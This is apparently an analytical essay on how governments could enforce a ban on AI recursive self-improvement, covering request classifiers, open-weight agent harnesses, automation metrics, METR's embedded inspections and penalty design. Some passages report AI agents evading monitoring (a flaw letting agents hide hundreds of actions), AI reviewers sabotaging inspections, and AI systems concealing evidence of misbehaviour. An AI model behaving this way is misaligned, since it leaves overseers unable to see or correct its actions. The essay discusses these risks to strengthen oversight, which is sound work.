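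The objections came from people who rarely agree with one another. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball thought that "secret sabotage" made it much more plausible that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Futurism reported that Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted only itself to do AI research.

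The LessWrong post argues that users who can't see a safeguard can't report its mistakes, so the developer loses the feedback it needs to correct them. The author also asked friends who do safety research whether their work would trigger the safeguard. Almost none could tell, and they became reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. So the policy may have hindered some safety research well outside the 0.03%.

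Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI raised the objection that matters most for enforcing a ban. Anthropic was letting its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that if the aim were to slow self-improvement, the company with the top model should stop using it for such research and let others have it. (Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement and was only pointing out what he saw as an inconsistency.) His alternative wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, because competitors could use the best model to overtake Anthropic. But he is right that the safeguard monitored Anthropic's customers and left the self-improvement loop inside Anthropic alone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the motive may have been partly competitive but thinks the company was entitled to it.

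Anthropic reversed the invisible part within about two days and apologized. Under the revised system card of June 11, flagged requests go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. Developers who use Claude's API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result. One reader of the LessWrong post was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which is far from frontier development. He said the quality was still high and that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. His experience shows both how a classifier can go wrong and why the hidden version had upset people.

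The safeguard itself remains in place. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, lists a "frontier_llm" category and warns that benign machine-learning work can trigger it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that false positives in this category were low, and it now charges for these refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around them. The user help page describes a "narrow set" of tasks that includes writing low-level code for some unusual chips. The revised system card no longer gives the 0.03% estimate, which applied to the original version.

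Even if the safeguard made no mistakes, it would be a flawed way to enforce a ban, because it detects the subject of a request and can't tell whether AI or people are doing the research. The classifier may flag an engineer who designs a training cluster by hand and asks Fable 5 one question about it, but miss an agent that spends all night rewriting its own instructions. Still, Anthropic has shown that a provider can check every request to a widely used model and respond to it immediately.

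### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 90% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which yields 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms.

- Correct flags: 90% of 100, or 90.
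- False flags: 0.1% of 999,900, or about 1,000.
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 / 1,090, or about 8%.

About eleven in twelve flags are wrong because innocent requests outnumber prohibited ones by nearly 10,000 to one. Catching all 100 prohibited requests would raise the share of correct flags only from about 8% to about 9%. Cutting the error rate on innocent requests to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%, but a classifier that flags less readily usually misses more prohibited requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes this as a matter of time and repeated adjustment.

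At Anthropic's original estimate of 0.03%, the classifier would flag 300 requests per million. If only 100 of those million requests were prohibited, 200 of the 300 flags would be false alarms even if the classifier caught all 100. The true number of prohibited requests could be much higher or lower than 100, and it would depend on the statute's definition.

How much false flags matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the user only gets an answer from a slightly weaker model, a provider can probably tolerate flags that are right 8% of the time. At that rate, a regulator that opened an investigation for every flag would spend nearly all its time on innocent people.

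The regulator would do better to judge whole projects. Suppose the same million requests come from 10,000 projects with 100 requests each, all the prohibited requests belong to one project, and the regulator investigates only projects with at least five flags. The prohibited project would have about 90 flags, while an innocent project would have 0.1 on average. If the classifier's mistakes were random, the chance that any innocent project reached five flags would be less than one in a thousand. The regulator would almost certainly investigate only one project, the prohibited one.

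Unfortunately, the mistakes would cluster, because a classifier that confuses safety research with frontier development will do so repeatedly in the same project. Suppose that 20 innocent projects get 20 flags each and the other 600 false flags are scattered thinly among the rest. The regulator would then investigate 21 projects, of which only one, or about 5%, would be prohibited, a lower share than before. But investigating 21 projects is far less work than investigating 1,090 separate requests, and an investigator who can see a whole project is much more likely to understand it.

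The method also works only if the prohibited requests are grouped in the same project. If they were spread over 100 projects, one in each, the five-flag rule would find none of them. If a company used several providers, no single provider could see all the requests.

To judge projects, a provider has to store requests and link them over weeks or months, which is more intrusive than checking each request and deleting it. Vetting customers in advance could remove many of the 20 innocent projects from the list. Anthropic already does this for cybersecurity, giving approved users access that its safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* explains that, in return, these users generally have to let the company retain their data. AI safety groups might accept similar terms, though some would dislike having to ask a frontier developer for permission to study frontier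 models.

### Agents that no provider watches

All of this assumes that a provider receives the requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so that nobody else receives them. If the user rents machines to do this, the cloud provider knows how many and for how long, but there is no such record if the user owns the machines.

Open-source agents make it fairly easy to build a small self-improvement loop on top of such a model. Schmid describes Pi, an agent that starts with four tools for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. It can write more tools, load them and keep working. In DeepSeek Harness, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, almost every part of the agent is replaceable, including the code that controls its main loop.

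These changes can noticeably improve performance for very little money. In one experiment that Schmid reports, an agent spent 17 hours improving the harness around Kimi K3, an open-weight model. This used about $50 of computing, an amount that no compute threshold would cover. K3 went from completing 69 of the 89 tasks in a benchmark to completing 79. The agent had improved how the harness retried failed steps and detected loops, and the model's weights stayed the same.

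This can also happen with models that do have a provider. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that harness changes work on any model an agent can reach through an interface. They take effect immediately and need no training. The provider would receive requests about editing code, while the improvement accumulated in the customer's files.

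A detector that looked for the self-improvement loop would flag a large part of the software industry. In this loop, an agent edits its own files, a program scores the result, and the agent keeps whatever scores best. In 69% of the 45 self-improving systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, a machine could check the result at no cost. But software teams have also used automatic tests to accept or reject changes for decades, and many now let agents write the changes.

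It isn't clear that a government should try to detect most of these agents. Schmid doesn't count them as recursive, because people still set the test and nobody has shown that an improved agent gets better at finding the next improvement. Some of the gains are also unreliable. In one benchmark he cites, giving agents a memory of earlier work often made no difference. To enforce a law covering every such agent, officials would have to search private computers for edited text files, which seems hopeless and out of proportion to the danger.

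The danger would be greater if companies used these agents to produce training material for the next model, as Schmid expects them to. But someone would still have to train that model, and a cloud provider can see a large training run.

### Measuring automation inside the company

Output per researcher is easy to misread as evidence of self-improvement, even though the point of automating research is to get more of it from the same staff. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, moves 50 of them to sales and lets agents take over their experiments. Output per researcher doubles, although the company makes discoveries no faster than before. If the company instead buys twice as many chips, output per researcher may rise without any further automation.

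A statute would also have to specify a single baseline period and a single way of counting. *When AI builds itself* measures Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer against 2024 in one place and against 2021–2025 in another. Reporting figures for individual employees would amount to workplace surveillance, and reporting them for the whole company would show competitors how fast it was progressing.

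Researchers have therefore proposed using several measures together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) lists metrics from three sources. Some come from experiments that test how well AI performs research tasks, and whether it helps more with safety or with making models more capable. Others come from staff surveys, for example on how closely people oversee AI's part in high-stakes decisions. The rest track the company's daily work, including how far AI systems are involved in significant decisions.

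Chan and colleagues also define an oversight gap, which is the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. This gap seems more useful to track than the share of code that AI writes, because a company could safely hand over a lot of work to agents if its ability to check that work grew as fast. To test that ability, the company could direct an AI system to sabotage some experiments and see whether its oversight caught the sabotage. It could also record how many defects got through and how long people took to find the serious ones.

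*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticizes these proposals on three grounds. Many of the metrics lag behind events, so a company may learn that it had too little oversight only after defects have appeared. Nobody has determined what value of any metric would mean the risk is too high. And the sabotage test, as Chan and colleagues describe it, checks whether automated systems catch the saboteur, which doesn't show that people understand the work. Chan and colleagues regard their capability tests as leading indicators. These tests can give early warning that AI could take over a research task, but they can't show that a company has let AI do so.

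Anthropic publishes some of these figures but hasn't set levels at which they would trigger limits on automation, according to *Comprehension Audits*. Its closest equivalent is a pair of tests for whether a model poses risks from automated research. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. It also judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. Two months later, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. The two findings may be compatible, because METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI.

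A regulator would do better to look for changes in several figures at once. If agents were designing more of the experiments, people were spending less time on each review, and serious defects were taking longer to find, the company would probably be losing control of the process, even though each change might have an innocent explanation. The regulator could see this without reading source code, but it would have to get every figure from the company and have someone compare them with the raw logs.

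## Inspection and verification inside companies

A regulator that gets its figures from an AI company eventually has to send an inspector to check them against what the company does. An inspector with the legal power to enter a frontier developer's offices, read its code and logs, and question its staff would learn far more than a cloud provider can. But to establish that the company had broken a ban on recursive self-improvement, she would also need to know whether people or AI systems had done the research.

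*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 study by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce limits on AI research.

### The agreement behind the study

Scher starts from the draft treaty he and his colleagues published in 2025, which would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely. Progress depends mainly on computing power, algorithms and data. If a treaty controlled only chips, researchers could still get more out of the chips they had, so the draft restricts research as well. Governments would locate most of the world's AI chips and monitor their use, ban some research, and monitor closely related research. Because the signatories wouldn't trust one another to police themselves, an international technical body might check compliance.

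The study considers several possible violators. A government might run a secret project in a hidden data centre, an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the ban while obeying most other laws, and a few academics might continue the research out of conviction. Inspectors know where to find the company, but they would first have to discover that the secret project existed.

Violations would be easier for an inspector to identify under the treaty than under a ban on RSI. The treaty would make all research that advances frontier models illegal, so finding a new training method of that kind would be enough. Under the narrow ban that Bengio wants, people could still invent such methods and use AI to help, so the inspector would have to work out how the company had come up with the method. A mechanism that works well for the treaty may therefore not be much use for a ban on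 RSI.

### What helps and hinders an inspector

Researchers have to test most new ideas on chips, but the first tests can be small. Scher cites a 2025 paper by Barnett, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic advances behind the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a lot of useful research could take place below its limit. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8.

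Testing an idea at scale is harder to hide. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so a company that wants to improve its next frontier model has to test them on more chips. Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips holds back frontier research, so it is hard to say how much it would help to monitor large experiments.

Few people can do this research, which also helps. Scher's estimates run from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. He also guesses that a criminal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative.

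Automation would remove part of this advantage. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, but once AI can do the research, the project will need only the chips. On the other hand, people have fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring an AI closely than to monitoring a person. This may make inspectors' work easier at a company that has let them in, because a log can record every command an agent gives but not a researcher's private thoughts.

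### The catalogue

Scher sorts the mechanisms by what they target. The last column of the table gives the main condition for each group to work.

| Target | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Somebody who knows, or a lead to follow |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | AI-assisted code review | Organizations that register and accept monitoring |
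| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Knowledge of where most AI chips are |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Action before such AI exists |

He ranks the mechanisms within each group informally, weighing their effectiveness against drawbacks such as lost privacy and the technical work they still need. He gives no scores and doesn't compare the groups. Five of the 28 mechanisms aren't verification in the usual sense. For example, one has world leaders declare that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence, even for people following orders.

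The first mechanism in the last group comes closest to preventing RSI altogether. A treaty might limit code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But Scher concedes that evaluators can't currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A model trained under these limits would presumably also be a poor programmer, so companies that sell coding agents would fight the rule.

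He is unsure how easily countries could verify a ban on research. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find them. For declared companies, he prefers automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do. He also warns that governments could misuse some verification mechanisms for surveillance or political repression.

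### Accounting for computation

An inspector can try to account for all the computing that a company's chips could have done in a month. She counts the chips and the hours they were available, and the company gives her a record of every job, including who submitted it, its purpose and how many chips it used. She checks these records against power use and memory traffic, which can help distinguish training a model from running one. She ends up with a list of jobs she can explain and some computing she can't. Scher compares this kind of monitoring to the tools cloud providers use to look for unauthorized cryptocurrency mining.

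Even a small share of unexplained chip time can hide a lot of research. A hypothetical company with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If an inspector can account for 97% of them, 216,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. About half of the advances in Barnett's paper took less than roughly 10^21 operations each. An experiment of that size takes about 700 chip-hours if each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The unexplained 3% could therefore contain about 300 such experiments, although crashed jobs and idle machines might explain it just as well.

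The inspector also depends on what the company reports. A job marked as a routine evaluation might really be testing a new training method, and chips in an undeclared building wouldn't appear in the accounts.

Compute multipliers could also bring a training run below a legal threshold. A tenfold saving would cut a run of 5 × 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^24, half the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher suggests testing finished models for improvements that the declared computing and known methods can't explain. But researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities accurately from what went into it, and models increasingly recognize tests, so he would treat a surprising score only as a reason to investigate. Under a ban on RSI, such a score would be even weaker evidence, because the improvement might have come from a person's new idea rather than an AI's.

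Even if a company's accounts separated the chips running agents from the chips training models, they wouldn't show whether staff or agents chose the experiments. The company might spend as much on agents in either case. But if the law required human approval of large training runs, an inspector could use the accounts to identify which runs needed approval and ask to see the approval for each.

### Automated review of code

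An AI could read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report to human inspectors only what is relevant to compliance, such as a file containing a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets better than letting inspectors read everything, and the AI could cover far more material than they could. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws.

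The inspector would have to be sure that the AI had reviewed all of the code. A company could give the AI a cleaned-up copy, or a researcher could keep an experiment on another machine. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would expose later changes but not code left out of it. The reviewing AI might also miss violations, be manipulated, or sabotage the inspection. Sabotage is a concern because the most capable reviewer available might be a model from the company under inspection.

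Scher would have an AI review the code for large training runs in the same way, to check for new methods relevant to frontier AI. Someone who made a discovery in a small secret data centre would probably want to exploit it on a large cluster, where inspectors could catch it. This is a good way to enforce the treaty, but inspectors enforcing a ban on RSI couldn't tell from a new method alone whether a person or an agent came up with it.

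To find that out, the reviewer would need the agents' transcripts and the approval records as well as the code. Scher separately proposes classifiers that read all the inputs and outputs of AI models. He expects that companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but would find it very hard to prove to an outsider that the screening covers every machine.

With these records, a reviewer might find that an agent proposed a change at 2:14 a.m. and launched a training run with it at 2:15, and that nobody had opened the file. That would be strong evidence that no person had checked the change. If an engineer had opened the file and clicked "approve", it would be much harder to show that the engineer hadn't understood the change.

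### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees know things that logs don't record, such as whether anyone at the weekly review meeting ever objects. Inspectors can question them, or they can come forward themselves. Scher would give whistleblowers secure channels, including anonymous ones, and strong incentives. His model is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in another country's secret project, he suggests offering asylum to them and their families.

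A company might also have to file regular statements that it is doing no forbidden research, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. This requirement would be cheap, but Scher thinks it wouldn't work against a highly competent violator. Still, some employees who would never report their employer might refuse to sign a false statement.

Statements from people can be mistaken or malicious, so an inspector would use them mainly to decide which records to examine. Scher also considers polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. He thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, although this would be unfair to innocent engineers who failed the test.

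Testimony is probably the best evidence for telling permitted assistance from forbidden self-improvement, because an engineer knows whether she chooses the experiments or only hears about them afterwards. But as a company automates more of its research, fewer people can report a violation. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is about 87%. If five people know, it is about 5%. Larger rewards would raise these odds, but a company that had fully automated its research might have hardly any witnesses left.

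### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes something similar for high-risk AI developers. An inspector who works in the building can compare the documents with what people do and follow up on an odd answer the same day. Her access and time limit how complete her report can be.

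Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went further, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access".

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. (UA.News describes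 these categories as grounds for removing material from METR's reports, which is a looser restriction.)

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, conducts a narrow review and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will get more information than SecureBio and won't need approval to publish, though Anthropic can still require redactions.

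If METR can't see model architecture, its access is too narrow for enforcing a ban on RSI. Architecture is the design of the network, including its parts and how they connect. An agent that redesigned the architecture for the next model would be doing what supporters of a ban want to stop, and METR might not be able to examine the change. A government inspector would need a legal right to see the architecture, and Anthropic would presumably resist.

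Six people also can't check everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they can't audit a frontier laboratory at all, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. He is right that METR will miss things, though a small team could still check a short list of important decisions.

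Evaluators' independence is also in doubt. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models). But the companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure.

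Giving outsiders so much access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### What METR learned and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed is separate from the embedded team, although METR published it three weeks after the company announced that team. The assessment began well before the embedded programme, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. It therefore shows what evaluators can learn from data and interviews that a company agrees to provide, which is less than they could learn with employee-like access.

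Infobae reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29. METR received figures on training computation, algorithmic efficiency and spending on agents, along with staff surveys and scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes a list that also includes information on how much progress was attributed to particular employees, and internal documents about research AI had done autonomously. An inspector enforcing a ban on RSI would want to start with those two items.

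METR's inside access to Anthropic changed the findings. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, but METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which showed that the public version understated the speed-up.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive. It also kept particularly sensitive subjects out of the interviews. Anthropic then redacted parts of METR's report of about 100 pages, so the public saw even less than METR did. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

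Redactions are a smaller problem for enforcement than for public debate, because a regulator could read the full report and a judge could hear the evidence in private. Uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence would be harder to overcome, and a defence lawyer would use it to challenge the case. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

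Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had raised a related concern in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". AI companies rarely make standardized safety claims that someone could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. A statute could help with the first problem by requiring a company to show, for instance, that a person had approved every large training run. Evaluators could check that claim even if they couldn't tell whether the run was safe.

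### OpenAI's pledge and an earlier pilot

OpenAI promised to introduce a similar arrangement, but it isn't clear from public reports whether it has. UA.News still described the arrangement as a promise in mid-October. A week later, METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published a summary of an embedded evaluation at OpenAI, but they did that work between July 21 and August 11, before Amodei made his proposal in September.

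The evaluators at OpenAI had more restricted access than METR had at Anthropic. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each nonprofit sent one researcher, whom OpenAI staff accompanied on site. The researchers could see internal code and documentation, but only on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

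They found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

An inspector who relies on agent logs could miss forbidden work even at an honest company, because the company might not know about it either. METR warned in early October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record such evidence as critical security infrastructure. An inspector would be wise to test the logging first, for example by having an agent carry out a known series of harmless steps and checking that every step appears in the logs.

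### Why laboratories are harder to inspect than plants

Scher takes several precedents from nuclear and chemical inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare relevant activities and show inspectors their records, and inspectors may interview staff at the facilities they visit. The convention also provides for short-notice inspections of any facility in any member country, which the country has no right to refuse. But no country has ever requested one, so the provision offers little evidence of how short-notice inspections of AI developers would go.

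Scher expects secret AI research to be harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes that intelligence agencies have looked for in the past. Data centres and chips are the only things AI research needs that take up much space, and a project can get by with relatively few chips.

The comparison with power plants is even weaker. A resident nuclear inspector watches a plant at a fixed site, while an AI company's work may consist of thousands of small experiments on chips in several places. The same chips can be used for a forbidden experiment one day and to answer customers' questions the next. An inspector visiting the data centre would see nothing unusual and would have to rely on records, most of which the company keeps.

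### Inspecting a single training run

A government regulating only the largest developers would have an easier task than the treaty's inspectors, because it would already know who those developers were. If the law required people to review and approve every training run of more than 10^25 operations, an inspector could find each run in the computing accounts and ask to see the approval for it.

An inspector could check a sample of the changes instead of reading them all. If the company had approved 2,000 changes for one run, she could choose 50 at random, compare them with the agents' transcripts, and ask the reviewers privately why they approved them. If 5% of the 2,000 had received no real review, she would have about a 93% chance of sampling at least one of them. If only ten had received none, her chance would be about 22%. A single unreviewed change to a model's objectives could matter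 more than a hundred to its charts, so she should check all of the most consequential changes and sample the rest.

A small team could do this and would have a good chance of catching a company that had largely given up on human review. The team would have more trouble identifying reviewers who only half understood the changes but could give sensible reasons for them, particularly if an agent had written those reasons. It would also have no authority over research that agents did below the threshold.

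## Penalties, competition and foreign developers

If an inspector finds a large training run that nobody reviewed, the severity of the penalty will partly determine whether other companies have their own runs reviewed.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in 1968. A company that weighs only money obeys a rule when

p × F > G

where *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and punish it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule.

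Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $50 billion and could gain a few months' lead, worth $5 billion, by letting agents do its research unreviewed. A fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion, so the company would come out $3.5 billion ahead even if it were certain to pay, and better inspection couldn't change that. To deter the company, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion if detection were certain, $10 billion if the chance of detection were 50%, and $50 billion, a full year's turnover, if it were 10%.

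Nobody knows the value of *G*. If the lead were worth only $1 billion, the same $1.5 billion fine would deter the company as long as the chance of punishment was above 67%. But a company that expected the first developer of full RSI to dominate the industry would value the lead at far more than $5 billion, and perhaps no fine it could afford would deter it.

A smaller fine can be enough if the government can also take away the gain. The company then obeys when p × (F + G) > G, so a $1.5 billion fine is enough if the chance of punishment is above 77%. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A court could order an AI company to delete a model too, but the company's researchers would still remember the training methods their agents had discovered, and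 those might be worth more than the model.

### Prison, dissolution and lost time

The best argument for personal liability is that a company can pay a fine out of its profits but can't serve a prison sentence for its managers. If a manager expects a breach to add $10 million to the value of her shares, and would give up $100 million to stay out of prison, a chance of conviction just above 10% is enough to deter her. At the same odds, deterring a company that expects to gain $5 billion would take a fine of about $50 billion. Personal liability works less well on a founder who already has billions, or on someone who sincerely believes that a less careful rival will get there first, because money isn't all they are weighing.

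Dissolving the company is an even larger penalty. If the company is worth $500 billion, a chance of dissolution slightly above 1% creates an expected loss larger than the $5 billion gain.

A regulator could also punish a company by barring it from using chips for training. If unreviewed automation gains the company three months and the ban lasts a year, the company loses more time than it gains, on average, once the chance of punishment is above 25%. It could keep selling its existing models, so its customers would hardly notice. This penalty seems better suited to a race than a fine, because the company broke the law to gain a few months' lead. The regulator would need a licensing system or the power to order cloud providers to stop supplying the company.

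### The penalties on offer

The table compares the penalties in existing laws and in the bills with the $5 billion gain in the example.

| Law or bill | Main penalties | Compared with a $5 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | 5,000 violations at the maximum |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Nearly 1,700 violations at the maximum |
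| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion at the maximum |
| S. 2938, Hawley's bill | At least $1 million a day | Almost 14 years at the minimum |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison, a 10-year ban from the industry, loss of authorization, forfeiture | Potentially much larger |
| Khanna's plan | Criminal penalties of unpublished length | Unknown |

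The state fines are small because they mostly punish a company for failing to publish or report something, and $1 million may be plenty for a late report. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which is a stronger power than its fines. The daily fine in S. 2938 applies to companies that deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* calls this "real enforcement teeth", which is true for a start-up but not for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

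The Sanders–Casar penalties matter for RSI because they cover precursors to superintelligence. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, the bill's list of these precursors includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and an adviser who helped draft the bill said the aim was to prevent RSI.

Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* gives the fullest account of who would face which penalty. Decision-makers at authorized companies, and people outside those companies, could face prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions. Other people could lose the right to work in the AI industry for 10 years, with a review process and possible exemptions for whistleblowers. An ordinary engineer may well find the threat of a ban more believable than prison, and 10 years away from a fast-moving field could end her career.

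Reports differ on what the bill's "corporate death penalty" means. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes it as forcing a company to dissolve, canceling its charter and permanently ending its business. Teknófilo reports that the company could lose its authorization and the assets and intellectual property connected with the violation, and that it could appeal. The second version is less drastic, but losing authorization could still put a company that works only on frontier AI out of business.

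The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sen. Sanders' office compares the Sanders–Casar bill's prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, since federal law sets a *minimum* of 25 years for unauthorized making of an atomic weapon. A closer match is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, as CoinGeek notes. But that law punishes wilful violations, while recklessness would be enough under the bill.

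### Why severe penalties may go unused

People don't seem to respond to punishment as Becker's formula predicts, with a doubled penalty making up for a halved chance of being punished. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of criminology research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much better evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime than that longer sentences do. Most of this research is about street crime, and executives may weigh the risks more carefully. Still, a 2016 review of research on corporate crime by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues found the most consistent effects where authorities combined several measures instead of relying on one.

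Harsher penalties can also make punishment less certain. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the defendant. Prosecutors can be just as reluctant to destroy a large company. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for Enron. The firm collapsed and tens of thousands of people had to find other jobs before the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. Federal prosecutors have often settled with large companies since then.

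This changes the result for dissolution. Suppose the authorities have a 50% chance of catching the $500 billion company, but courts dissolve only one offender in a hundred. The expected loss is then $2.5 billion, half the gain, so the threat would not deter the company. A year without chips would deter it if the penalty were imposed every time.

Vague definitions make the problem worse. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favours business-friendly AI laws, told reporters that the penalties were ill-defined and probably unconstitutional, and that some executives might say they had already passed the bill's threshold. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If nearly every large developer were in breach on the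 first day, officials would have to choose whom to prosecute, and they might prosecute nobody or decide for political reasons. Max's group has an interest in the outcome, but he is probably right on this point. The sponsors could answer him by reserving prison for a clear act, such as starting a large run after the regulator had refused permission, and using suspensions for other violations.

Some of the people who might face these penalties support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who support it. Unlike longer prison sentences, legal protection for whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection, because staff like these might then report violations.

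### Work abroad and open-weight models

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If a ban didn't clearly apply abroad, an American company could have a foreign subsidiary run the agents it couldn't lawfully run at home.

Congress could close much of that gap by covering American companies and citizens wherever they work. Commerce Department rules have done something similar since 2022 by restricting Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China. Sen. Hawley's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) would add a chapter to the federal criminal code on AI research and development that benefits China. The bill does not address self-improvement, but a ban on RSI could use the same method. Researchers could still quit their jobs and move abroad, and their new country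 might refuse to extradite them if the research was legal there.

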